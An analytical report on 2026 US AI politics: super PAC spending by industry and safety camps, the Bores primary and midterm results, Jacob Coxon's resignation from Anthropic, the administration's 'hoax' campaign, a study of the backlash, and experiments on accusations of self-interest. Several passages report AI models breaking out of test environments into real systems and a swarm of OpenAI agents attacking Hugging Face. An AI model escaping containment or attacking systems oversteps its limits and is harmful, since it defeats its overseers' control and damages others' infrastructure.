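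The condition limits how Public First Action can use Anthropic's gifts, but it has less effect on the group's overall spending. Donors who set no such condition had given at least $60 million, more than enough to cover the $24.3 million that went to super PACs. Anthropic may well have kept its word, but its gifts still made a larger campaign possible, because they could pay for education that the group would otherwise have had to fund itself. They may also raise the legal limit on its election spending. If that spending has to stay below half of the total, a group that spends $40 million on education can spend almost $40 million on elections.

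The safety side had other donors by the autumn. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* on 14 October that safety groups and individuals had spent $48 million on the elections. The individuals included researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds. Guardrails Alliance, a new group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in effective altruism in New York, told Curi that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future's early campaign. He feared that a rich and "ruthless" group would frighten politicians into silence.

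### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that by 19 February a super PAC in Leading the Future's network had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages against him, and that Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending an initial $450,000 to support him. A month later, spending against him had reached $2.2 million. Leading the Future's spokesperson told ABC News, as Good Morning America reported, that Bores was "a hypocrite" whose policies would damage American innovation and jobs. Bores replied that a few Trump donors who had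 made billions from AI wanted no regulation of it.

Final spending was far higher. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen also spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores through his own super PAC. The two totals differ by about that amount, so Stan's $15 million may include Larsen's money.

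Bores's supporters spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, which had attacked him, but he came second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, which would mean the attacks made him better known. Bores himself thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Both men have reason to favour that account, and $15 million of favourable advertising would have made him better known even without the attacks. The contest does show that neither side could simply buy the result. It may also have changed the industry's tactics, since Sledge found the AI super PACs cut back sharply after the primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

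### Totals and the results of November

In June Leading the Future was still ahead of Public First, but by November the safety side as a whole had passed the industry. The November figures below come from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics that uses Transformer's tracker of FEC filings. They cover super PAC spending on advertising and other campaigning for or against candidates, but exclude direct contributions to candidates' campaigns.

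| Spending on federal candidates | Industry side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|
| Largest network only, about mid-June 2026 | over $22 million (Leading the Future) | over $13 million (Public First) |
| All AI-focused super PACs, 6 November 2026 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Share of the November total | 39% | 61% |

The figure for the industry side is probably a few million dollars too low. Hashim and Irwin had already put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October, and press reports put spending on one Senate race at $4.8 million, while the tracker recorded $3.2 million. Correcting for this would narrow the gap between the two sides but not close it. Curi's figure of $48 million for the safety side is higher than the tracker's figure from three weeks later, probably because Curi's includes individual donations.

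The industry spent more on that Senate race, in South Carolina, than on any other competitive general election. Leading the Future's network backed the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline". The network's candidates also lost the two other competitive races it had chosen, for House seats in Montana and North Carolina. Its wins were mostly in safe seats.

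The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener in California, a longtime supporter of AI safety laws. Of the five Republicans it backed, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Two new groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered close to the industry, all of whom lost.

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so a group that mostly attacked Republicans would have looked successful whatever it said about AI. Gage points out that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave. Public First's losses with Republicans fit the same explanation.

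### Whether the safety side is the richer lobby

The safety side accounts for 61% of the two sides' super PAC spending, so accusers who call it richer are right on that narrow measure, but the share depends on which groups are counted. Its $44.4 million includes Guardrails Alliance, which has support from two teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, which a former official of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign helps to lead. Gage classes both as "AI populists", who worry more about who controls AI than about catastrophe. Subtracting everything Guardrails had raised by October and the $4 million Tomorrow Together had announced leaves about $28.7 million, roughly the same as the industry's total.

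Spending is also a poor measure of power when one side holds money back. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a large fund and used it to punish opponents. Candidates may soften their views to avoid becoming the next target, which would not appear in any filing. The $20 million that Leading the Future did not spend may still worry candidates planning to run in 2028, though the threat is weaker after the losses of 2026.

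Election totals also omit lobbying and gifts such as Meta's $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund. The industry has far more money in reserve. The claim that safety groups are richer is true only for this kind of spending in this election, and the accusers usually make a much broader claim.

### Why Anthropic can count on either side

Anthropic is both a frontier AI company and the safety side's largest known donor. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic as part of the industry in calculating that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million before the midterms. Gage counts the network Anthropic funds as part of the safety side. Both choices are defensible, but the $180 million includes tens of millions of dollars that were not given to oppose regulation.

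The funding gap between the two sides depends on how Anthropic's donations are classified. If Anthropic's second $20 million came on top of the $80 million that Public First Action had already raised, the group has received at least $100 million, compared with the $125 million that Koltai reports for Leading the Future. Counting Anthropic's $40 million as industry money instead would make the totals $165 million for the industry and at least $60 million for Public First Action.

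Anthropic's policy requests may be a better guide to its motives than its products are. In February Anthropic (2026) opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards, and said that transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models. In July it added that governments should be able to slow or block dangerous models. These requests fit the bootlegger's role poorly, because a company using regulation to crush start-ups would be unlikely to want them exempted. Its support for tighter chip exports and for action against distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) fits better, because both would hurt Chinese competitors. The technology critic Molly White told NPR that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

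That division does not hold among staff, since OpenAI employees gave money to defeat candidates whom their company's president was helping to elect.

### Whether it is a popular movement without large donors

The safety side's election money does not support some defenders' description of that side as ordinary people standing up to billionaires. Anthropic gave $40 million, Larsen nearly $2 million and Amodei $1 million, and Public First Action has not had to name the donors behind at least $60 million more. The engineers and researchers who gave smaller sums are mostly well-paid professionals, and several work at the companies they want regulated.

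Anger at the industry nevertheless goes well beyond what these donors paid for. Voters in 10 states opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about "tech accountability", at an estimated cost of $60 million. It found only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so its count may be too high. Still, candidates in close races seldom spend scarce money on a subject their voters don't care about.

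Most of those advertisements were about living costs, data centres and corruption, and only some warned of AI's dangers. It would therefore be wrong to treat all this anger as support for the safety groups' cause or as the work of their donors. Public First Action could answer much of the suspicion about its role by publishing its list of donors. The law does not require it to, but the group has an obvious reason to do so because it campaigns for transparency from AI companies.

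## September 2026: a researcher's resignation and the campaign that followed

Two months before the midterm elections, a resignation at Anthropic made the danger of AI a leading news story and drew the White House into the argument over who was behind the warnings. On the evening of 8 September 2026, California time, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had left the company. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were racing towards an AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives".

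### The resignation and the replies from Anthropic

Coxon predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and gain real power and resources. He also claimed that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press but admit their fear in private, and he denied that any of this was a marketing stunt.

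Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the commercial pressure, but did not call it fake. According to Coxon, researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone, and said he was leaving the industry.

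The summer's accidents had made people ready to listen. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. It says Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. On 13 September the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the total at 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn. By 25 September Johnston was reporting 173 million views.

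These are counts of views, and one person can account for several, so the number of people was smaller. If both later figures are right, about 98% of the views came before President Trump first posted on the subject on 14 September. His attacks therefore did not create the story's audience, though they may have kept the story in the news.

Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" find one. A second current employee also replied in agreement.

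Hubinger's reply is good evidence for Coxon's claim about what people at Anthropic believe. Outsiders could not check what executives said in private, but Hubinger, a senior researcher, said it publicly under his own name. His reply is weaker evidence about the danger, since the 10% is a personal estimate and he and Coxon had worked at the same company. It also fits poorly with the theory that talk of doom is advertising, because telling the public that the company has no plan for its most important problem is an unlikely way to attract investors before a share sale.

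Senator Bernie Sanders responded on 9 September that he agreed with Coxon and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. On 12 September he published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) gives his two main reasons as the growing ability of AI to build the next generation of AI and July's attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and could cause damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He also proposed that outside evaluators assess the companies' models, and Bass (2026) says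 he suggested METR for the job.

Rivals supported him. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that weekend that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked the government to help with international coordination. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for a slower pace.

Amodei and Coxon largely agreed about the danger, but Coxon thought it was a reason to leave. Amodei wanted rules that would slow every company together and, as paddo observes, planned to keep building in the meantime. Someone who distrusts Anthropic can reasonably ask why its chief executive published the essay only after a former employee's posts went viral. The July incident had happened seven weeks earlier, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already asked for the same thing.

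### Trump's "hoax" posts and the Pentagon's slogan

Technology investors were the first to suggest, within days, that someone had manufactured the panic. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that David Sacks and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast suggested in the week of the resignation that it was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation). They tied it to the election season and to the threat that open-source AI, which anyone can download, poses to companies that sell access to their models.

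Trump took up the theme in a series of Truth Social posts on Monday 14 September. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX", alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said only China was happy about it. He grouped the warnings with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments, accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and called himself the "Hoax Buster". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

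That day Trump also called Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was being interviewed on stage at the *All-In* summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told an audience of technology executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over". Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, so Huang had as clear a commercial interest in the question as Amodei did.

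In one post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". This is hard to reconcile with his adviser Sacks's earlier accusation that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit from it. If strict rules would bankrupt the companies, their leaders are not asking for them out of greed, and if the rules would protect the companies from competitors, Trump had no need to worry about bankruptcy. Someone could argue that the executives misjudge their own interests, but that would make them mistaken rather than conspirators.

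Early that week, a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that demands for AI safety grew out of an ideology he considered "pretty dystopian", as Scribner reported on 15 September. According to Forlini, Michael also called the ideology "dangerous".

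Forlini also quotes Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, who accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission". She does not date the remark, so it is poor evidence of how the administration responded to Coxon. It may come from an earlier quarrel, since it concerns pressure on the armed forces rather than warnings of extinction, and the Pentagon had already tried to label Anthropic a security risk.

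On 16 September Sacks turned to Coxon, suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" his resignation, according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. The next day, in *Semafor*, Gold described the administration's posts as a pro-AI "meme campaign" that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026), a profile published the same day, called Coxon the face of AI safety.

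Attacking effective altruism (EA) was easier than rebutting the warnings. An official could make voters dislike a small movement just by pointing to its unusual opinions, but he would need evidence about computer security to show that a swarm of AI agents could not take over the internet. Forlini described the culture-war language as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation. She doubted that it was working, because public worry seemed to have grown since the campaign began.

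The administration also had economic reasons. It feared that a slowdown would help China and hurt a stock market that AI companies had lifted. Shares slipped on the Monday morning after Amodei's essay. Officials had a large stake in people believing the warnings were false, though they may sincerely have believed this themselves.

### The memo about Amodei

In the week of 21 September, a memo attacking EA began to circulate inside the White House. According to Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, it was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House. The memo called the movement a fringe collective that "built the AI-doom pipeline" and said that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". Some effective altruists work on the welfare of shrimp. The memo named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the EA network, and labeled the family's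 ties to the movement "The Anthropic knot".

Parts of the memo had a basis in fact. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had led the largest funder of AI safety work. But the memo also listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", subjects likely to alarm conservatives, and did not directly connect any of them to Dario Amodei. He has said he is not a member of the movement, and Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology". Those denials suited their company, which was about to sell shares to the public and had reason to avoid a fight with the president.

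Some of the hostility was personal and older than the resignation. One official told Curi and Caputo that when Anthropic's staff had asked months earlier about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". Not all the hostility came from Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told the same reporters that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

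The memo is a written plan of attack, and nobody who accuses the safety groups of running a secret campaign has yet produced a similar document from them. The memo began circulating about a week after Trump's first posts and the Pentagon's slogan, so it can't explain how the administration's campaign started. It shows that an ally wanted to give the attacks a more definite target after they had begun.

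Trump continued his campaign on 8 October, when he declared that anyone who said "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence" was "THE ENEMY". His preferred term was nearly the same as the one Coxon had used a month earlier for what he feared. Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026) noted that Trump's own White House was still using the old term.

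### Model Republic's study of the backlash

On 25 September Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project published an analysis of the backlash in *Model Republic*. He asked whether the backlash was honest scepticism about well-funded safety groups or a coordinated campaign linked to the AI industry, its super PACs and the White House.

Johnston worked in four steps, with help from AI tools:

1. He searched X for keywords associated with attacks on AI safety and collected more than 10,000 posts.
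2. From these he identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the attacks.
3. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another tied AI safety to the "woke left", a third criticised METR, and a fourth argued that existing liability law could do the work of new regulation.
4. He charted how often the accounts used each line of attack, and which accounts posted about which subjects on each day.

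All the lines of attack existed before September, but each became much more common right after the resignation. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay probably explains why so many people had opinions about METR, a small organisation that few of them would have had reason to mention before. The timing of Bass's post is consistent with this explanation, since he published his claim that METR depended on Anthropic's shares two days after the essay. The post also presented Coxon as a product of the same "Anthropic Network".

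Johnston concluded that an overlapping web of accounts with ties to the White House, the industry and its political operatives had in large part generated and spread the attacks. The accounts fall into these groups:

| Accounts | Their connection |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action | Political groups affiliated with the AI industry |
| Alliance for the Future | A group opposed to regulation that does not disclose its donors |
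| Andreessen Horowitz | A venture capital firm that funds some of the political groups |
| The White House | The government itself |
| The *All-In* podcast | Ties to the White House and to Innovation Council Action |
| A handful of other commentators | Uncertain links to the industry |
| Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams and Jim Stewartson | No known ties |

Sacks connects several of these. He co-hosts *All-In* and advises Trump. When Innovation Council Action appeared, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that he had given the group his blessing. The accounts with no known ties also posted heavily, and they don't share a political side. Adams calls himself the "Health Ranger". Stewartson is on the left and dismisses safety fears as industry hype, so he and Trump attacked the same warnings for almost opposite reasons.

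### Limits of the study

The study's main weakness is that Johnston chose accounts because they had taken part in the backlash, which can make a chart show a surge where none exists. Suppose 1,000 accounts each attack AI safety groups once in ten weeks, at random, so that about 100 attacks appear every week. A researcher who selects the 100 accounts that attacked in the tenth week and charts their posts will see nine weeks of silence followed by 100 attacks. If Johnston found his accounts mainly through what they wrote after 8 September, his charts overstate the rise for the same reason.

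Even so, the rise is probably real. Coxon's resignation was a very big story, and people who already disliked the safety movement had good reason to post about it. But this could also explain the rise without any coordination, since critics who had never spoken to one another would have responded to the same news in the same week.

Keyword searches and AI tools also introduce errors. A search for "doomer" finds hostile posts more easily than mild criticism in ordinary words, so the backlash may look cruder and more uniform than it was. AI tools can mistake a joke or a quotation for an attack. To check for this, people who did not know the study's purpose could sort a few hundred of the same posts by hand. How often they agreed with Johnston's categories would show how serious the problem is.

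Many of the connected accounts were also open about their interests. Leading the Future, for example, exists to oppose strict regulation of AI, so its posts on X opposing such regulation are unsurprising. Astroturfing requires concealed sponsorship, and the study has no direct proof of that or of an agreement among the accounts about what to post. Supporting the claim that insiders were responsible "in large part" would also require measuring their share of all the criticism on X, including posts from critics outside the sample.

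Johnston also leads an advocacy group that wants AI companies regulated. He chose the keywords, the accounts and the categories, and a hostile researcher would have chosen differently. His list of affiliations depends least on his judgement, because readers can check most of it against public records.

### Whether anyone paid the critics

A critic on Johnston's list could reply that nobody paid for the posts. The study gives no reason to doubt this for Roemmele, Adams and Stewartson. The reply is weaker for the political groups, whose donors pay their staff to make this argument. It is nearly irrelevant for a venture capital firm, which has reason to oppose rules that could reduce the value of its investments even if nobody pays it to.

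Safety researchers whose salaries come from donors worried about AI can just as fairly say that nobody tells them what to write. Anyone who accepts that answer from one side should accept it from the other, unless there is evidence of a specific payment for a specific message.

Some evidence of that kind appeared in November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, by Philip Dowdell, found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably received money over more than a year to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. The articles included defences of chip sales to China and attacks on "AI doomers". Dowdell traced the campaigns to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. Most posts showed no sign of sponsorship, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Greg Brockman, Marc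 Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action.

The disclosed advertisement is the strongest evidence here, since it identifies the sponsor and the message. Payment for the other posts is inferred from their pattern. The campaigns also began long before Coxon resigned, so they show that people were willing to pay for attacks on "doomers", but not that anyone paid for the surge in September. The publisher is again Johnston's group.

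### The same method applied to the safety side

A researcher who repeated Johnston's study on the people who spread Coxon's warning would very likely find a network too. Searches for "superintelligence" or "gambling with our lives" would show a sharp rise after 8 September, and many of the accounts would belong to staff of AI companies and of nonprofits with the same few donors. Within five days the heads of competing companies were asking for the same thing, and Amodei and Altman both used the word "pacing", which had been in the title of the employees' July open letter. On a chart, these patterns would look more coordinated than much of what Johnston found.

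Some of the apparent coordination would be coincidental. In the week of the resignation, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" in place for the safety of AI. His statement would match many of the same keywords and add to the appearance of coordination, although nothing connects it to Coxon.

Wang's October article in the *Stanford Review* came close to carrying out this exercise by hand. It treats the resignation, the Hugging Face incident and the employees' letter as three events that effective altruists used to gain influence. It also shows how easy it is to find ties. The article links Steven Adler, an organiser of the letter, to effective altruism partly through his former job at the Roots of Progress Institute. That group promotes technological progress, so having worked there is odd evidence of a plot to slow technology down.

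On 24 September, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent people in AI safety, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said he was not working with any third party. One source added that interviews the firm had booked in advance for Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, overlapped with the resignation.

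Knowing when DEY. began working with Coxon would settle much of this. If he hired the firm after his posts spread, he did what most people would do with hundreds of journalists calling, and his denial may have been true when he made it. If the firm knew beforehand, Coxon misled the public about a planned launch, and people who repeated his denial were wrong. The claim about Soares suggests the firm knew beforehand, but it comes from one anonymous source, and a publicist for AI safety figures routinely books interviews. The date would not affect Hubinger's statement, which he made publicly under his own name.

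The two sides compare as follows:

| Evidence | Critics of the safety side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|
| More posts after 8 September | Yes, in all nine lines of attack | Almost certainly |
| People with a financial interest | Investors and industry political groups | AI company staff and nonprofits with shared donors |
| Professional publicity | One disclosed advertisement and many suspected ones, mostly from before September | DEY., according to unnamed sources |
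| People with no known ties | Roemmele, Adams and Stewartson | Türk |
| A written plan | The White House memo, from after the first attacks | None published |

Coordination is easiest to establish for the government because it acted openly. The White House reposted the Pentagon's slogan, and the president and his officials made the same accusation in the same week. To test for coordination among everyone else, a better study would choose its accounts before the news breaks, from people on both sides who already post about AI, and then look for evidence that a shared reaction to the news cannot explain. This could include copied mistakes, like the one in January's posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, or posts that several accounts had prepared before the resignation became public.

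## Experiments on what accusations of self-interest do to belief

Tyler Johnston's charts suggest that attacks on AI safety groups multiplied in September 2026, but they can't show whether the attacks changed anyone's mind. Experiments can, because researchers randomly choose who reads an accusation, which makes those who read it and those who don't otherwise alike on average. Psychologists and political scientists have run such experiments on medical claims, corporate front groups and, more recently, AI. An accusation can make people trust the speaker less, doubt the claim, suspect similar groups, or side with their own party. Researchers have to measure these effects separately, since someone may distrust an AI company and still believe its warning.

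Several of the studies report effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the change divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of people's answers). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

### Conflicts of interest and flawed evidence

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Ralph Barnes, Heather Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks on a scientist with attacks on the scientist's evidence. It tested 439 American college students and then 199 American adults aged 23 to 83. Each participant read 12 scientific claims, six alone and six with an attack. The claims were all invented or too obscure for most people to have an opinion about, and they were mixed with 12 others to disguise the study's purpose.

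In one example, a Dr. Martinez reported that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some participants also read that his research had no control group, and others that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer for over eight years. Participants then rated the claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose), with instructions to judge whether it was true and ignore their opinion of the scientist. The table shows how much support fell compared with the same claims presented alone.

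| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study was flawed | 0.63 points (*d* = 0.44) | 0.57 points (*d* = 0.39) |
| The scientist had a conflict of interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| The scientist's degree came from a weak university | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
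| Colleagues thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

The first four attacks did about equal damage, with differences small enough to be due to chance. The two attacks on competence had no reliable effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the evidence to do more harm than an alleged conflict of interest. Their result is useful to accusers, because it is usually much easier to find out who paid a researcher than to find a flaw in the research.

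The participants' response may have been reasonable, since they knew nothing about the foot powder except what Martinez had reported. Barnes and colleagues did not ask what people thought before they heard each claim, so it is unclear whether the accusation returned them to their earlier view or made them disbelieve the claim. Many people have other information about AI, such as OpenAI's disclosure that its agents escaped in July, so one accusation against a safety group would probably affect them less.

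Accusing the scientist of faking the data in question attacked both the person and the evidence, but did no more damage than criticising the evidence alone. Barnes and colleagues suggest that one attack may remove most of the trust that can be lost. If so, a report listing 50 links between safety groups and their donors may persuade few more readers than one describing only the most embarrassing link.

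### Exposed front groups

A front group hides its sponsor behind a name that suggests a different purpose. *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) used three real front groups: the National Wetlands Coalition (whose sponsors included Exxon-Mobil), Citizens for Better Medicare (Merck) and Keep America Beautiful (Pepsi-Cola). All three opposed government action on the issues they were named for.

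The 204 participants were students at three universities in the American Midwest who favoured government action on wetlands, drug prices or litter. Over four weeks in April, they gave their opinions, then read either a warning about front groups or an unrelated article, then a press release from a front group, and finally a news story that revealed the group's sponsor and real aims. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

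| Rating | At the start | After the press release | After the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Credibility of the front group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the corporate sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

The press release weakened support for government action, and the exposure restored about four-fifths of the loss. The damage to reputations was greater, with the front group ending 0.60 points less credible than it had started and the sponsor 0.52 points less.

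However, all 204 students read the news story. Without a comparison group, Pfau and colleagues cannot rule out that something else lowered credibility between the third and fourth weeks, though the drop is large for a coincidence.

The comparison with AI safety groups is also loose. Citizens for Better Medicare opposed federal controls on drug prices under Medicare, whereas the Center for AI Safety openly says it wants protection from dangerous AI. Its critics mostly complain about donors anyone can look up. A safety group whose hidden sponsor wanted the opposite of what the group asked for would be a closer parallel, but no accuser has documented one.

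Lock and Seele also found that exposure damages the organisation itself. Participants who read short fictional descriptions saw an organisation that practised astroturfing as barely trustworthy or authentic and associated it with manipulation. Those who thought the practice was common trusted the organisation even less. This result suggests that repeated accusations are more harmful than the result about faked data does, but it doesn't show that hearing about astroturfing often causes the distrust, because people who are suspicious by nature may both think the practice is common and distrust the organisation.

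### Suspicion of similar groups

Exposing one dishonest group can hurt honest ones. In *Poisoning the Well* (2023), Walker and Le ran two survey experiments in which participants learned that a local advocacy organisation was a front, for a corporation in one experiment and for a think tank in the other. Some participants were told that the sponsor had an excellent reputation, some that it had a poor one, and some nothing about its reputation. In both experiments, trust in advocacy groups overall fell by a statistically significant, though not necessarily large, amount. Walker and Le call the mechanism "categorical stigmatization", meaning people hold one member's misconduct against the whole category.

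If the same thing happens in the debate over AI, safety groups could lose trust even when the exposed campaign belongs to the other side. *Model Republic*'s reports on influencers who took money to attack "doomers" may have made some readers warier of every group that campaigns about AI, including the one that publishes *Model Republic*. The effect could be stronger among safety groups, because they share donors and the public may see them as one organisation. But Walker and Le's participants learned of the deception as a fact, while most of the accusations against safety groups are disputed and may therefore spread less suspicion.

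### Disclosure, warnings and replies

Barnes and colleagues review several earlier studies which found that people care who pays for research. Australians trusted scientists less when a private company funded them than when a public university did, and Americans were more confident that a new drug was safe when a university rather than a drug company had paid for the safety research. Scientists who were asked what makes a colleague credible rated good methods as much more important than the source of funding. They may care less about the funder because they can judge the methods themselves, although the studies also asked different questions.

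*Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites work by Cain and colleagues in which people who learned of a conflict of interest discounted the biased experts' claims too little, and in some cases even trusted the experts more. Experts who have disclosed a conflict may also feel free to exaggerate, since they have already warned their listeners.

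This seems to contradict the foot powder experiment, where news of a consulting fee reduced belief. The difference may depend on who reveals the conflict. An expert who volunteers it may seem honest, but if a critic reveals it, the expert may seem to have been hiding it. If so, a safety group would gain trust by publishing its donors before an accuser does, though this would not make its research any better.

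Timing also matters when the warning comes from an opponent. In the front-group experiment, Pfau and colleagues randomly assigned 116 students to read a general warning headed "Beware of Groups that Seek to Mislead" a week before the press release. The other 88 read a magazine column about swearing in politics. This technique is called inoculation because a mild dose of the opposing case is supposed to help people resist it later.

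After the press release, support for government action averaged 5.45 among the students who had read the warning and 5.13 among the others. After the exposure, the averages were 5.70 and 5.27. These are modest gains, and the warning explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in students' opinions. The first difference is also borderline by the usual statistical standard, since its test result (*F* = 3.75) corresponds to about a 5% probability of a gap that large by chance. The warning did not change what students thought of the front group itself. (The warning's supposed source, Citizens for Corporate Responsibility, was itself fictitious.)

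Officials who call safety groups a lobby may be giving a similar warning to people who have not yet heard from those groups. But inoculation protects opinions that people already hold, so it should work best on listeners who already think AI is safe and do much less to reassure those who are already worried.

The accused had no chance to answer in either the foot powder experiment or the front-group experiment. A real safety group can deny the charge, publish its accounts or point out the accuser's own investments. These experiments do not show which of those replies works best, or whether replying just reminds people of the accusation.

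### Accusations of political bias

The best recent experiment on AI and partisan accusations concerns a chatbot rather than the safety community. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who believed something that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that a government's budget works like a household's. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind. Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

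- One group saw a blank screen.
- Another read that the model has biases, with no political direction, that AI companies try to correct.
- A third group read that the model had learned from data skewed towards the opposing party's sources.
- The last group read a stronger version, with information about the possible politics of OpenAI's Sam Altman and a picture of him with a politician from the opposing party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

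Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw the blank screen, by 0.93 points after the milder partisan message and by 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger accusation therefore cut persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely reversed their opinion dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%.

Both partisan messages reduced ChatGPT's persuasiveness more than the message about bias with no political direction, so people were reacting to the idea that ChatGPT favoured their opponents, not just that it had flaws. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no reliable difference between Republicans and Democrats, or between strong and weak partisans. Despite the accusation, ChatGPT's arguments kept about 72% of their persuasive effect.

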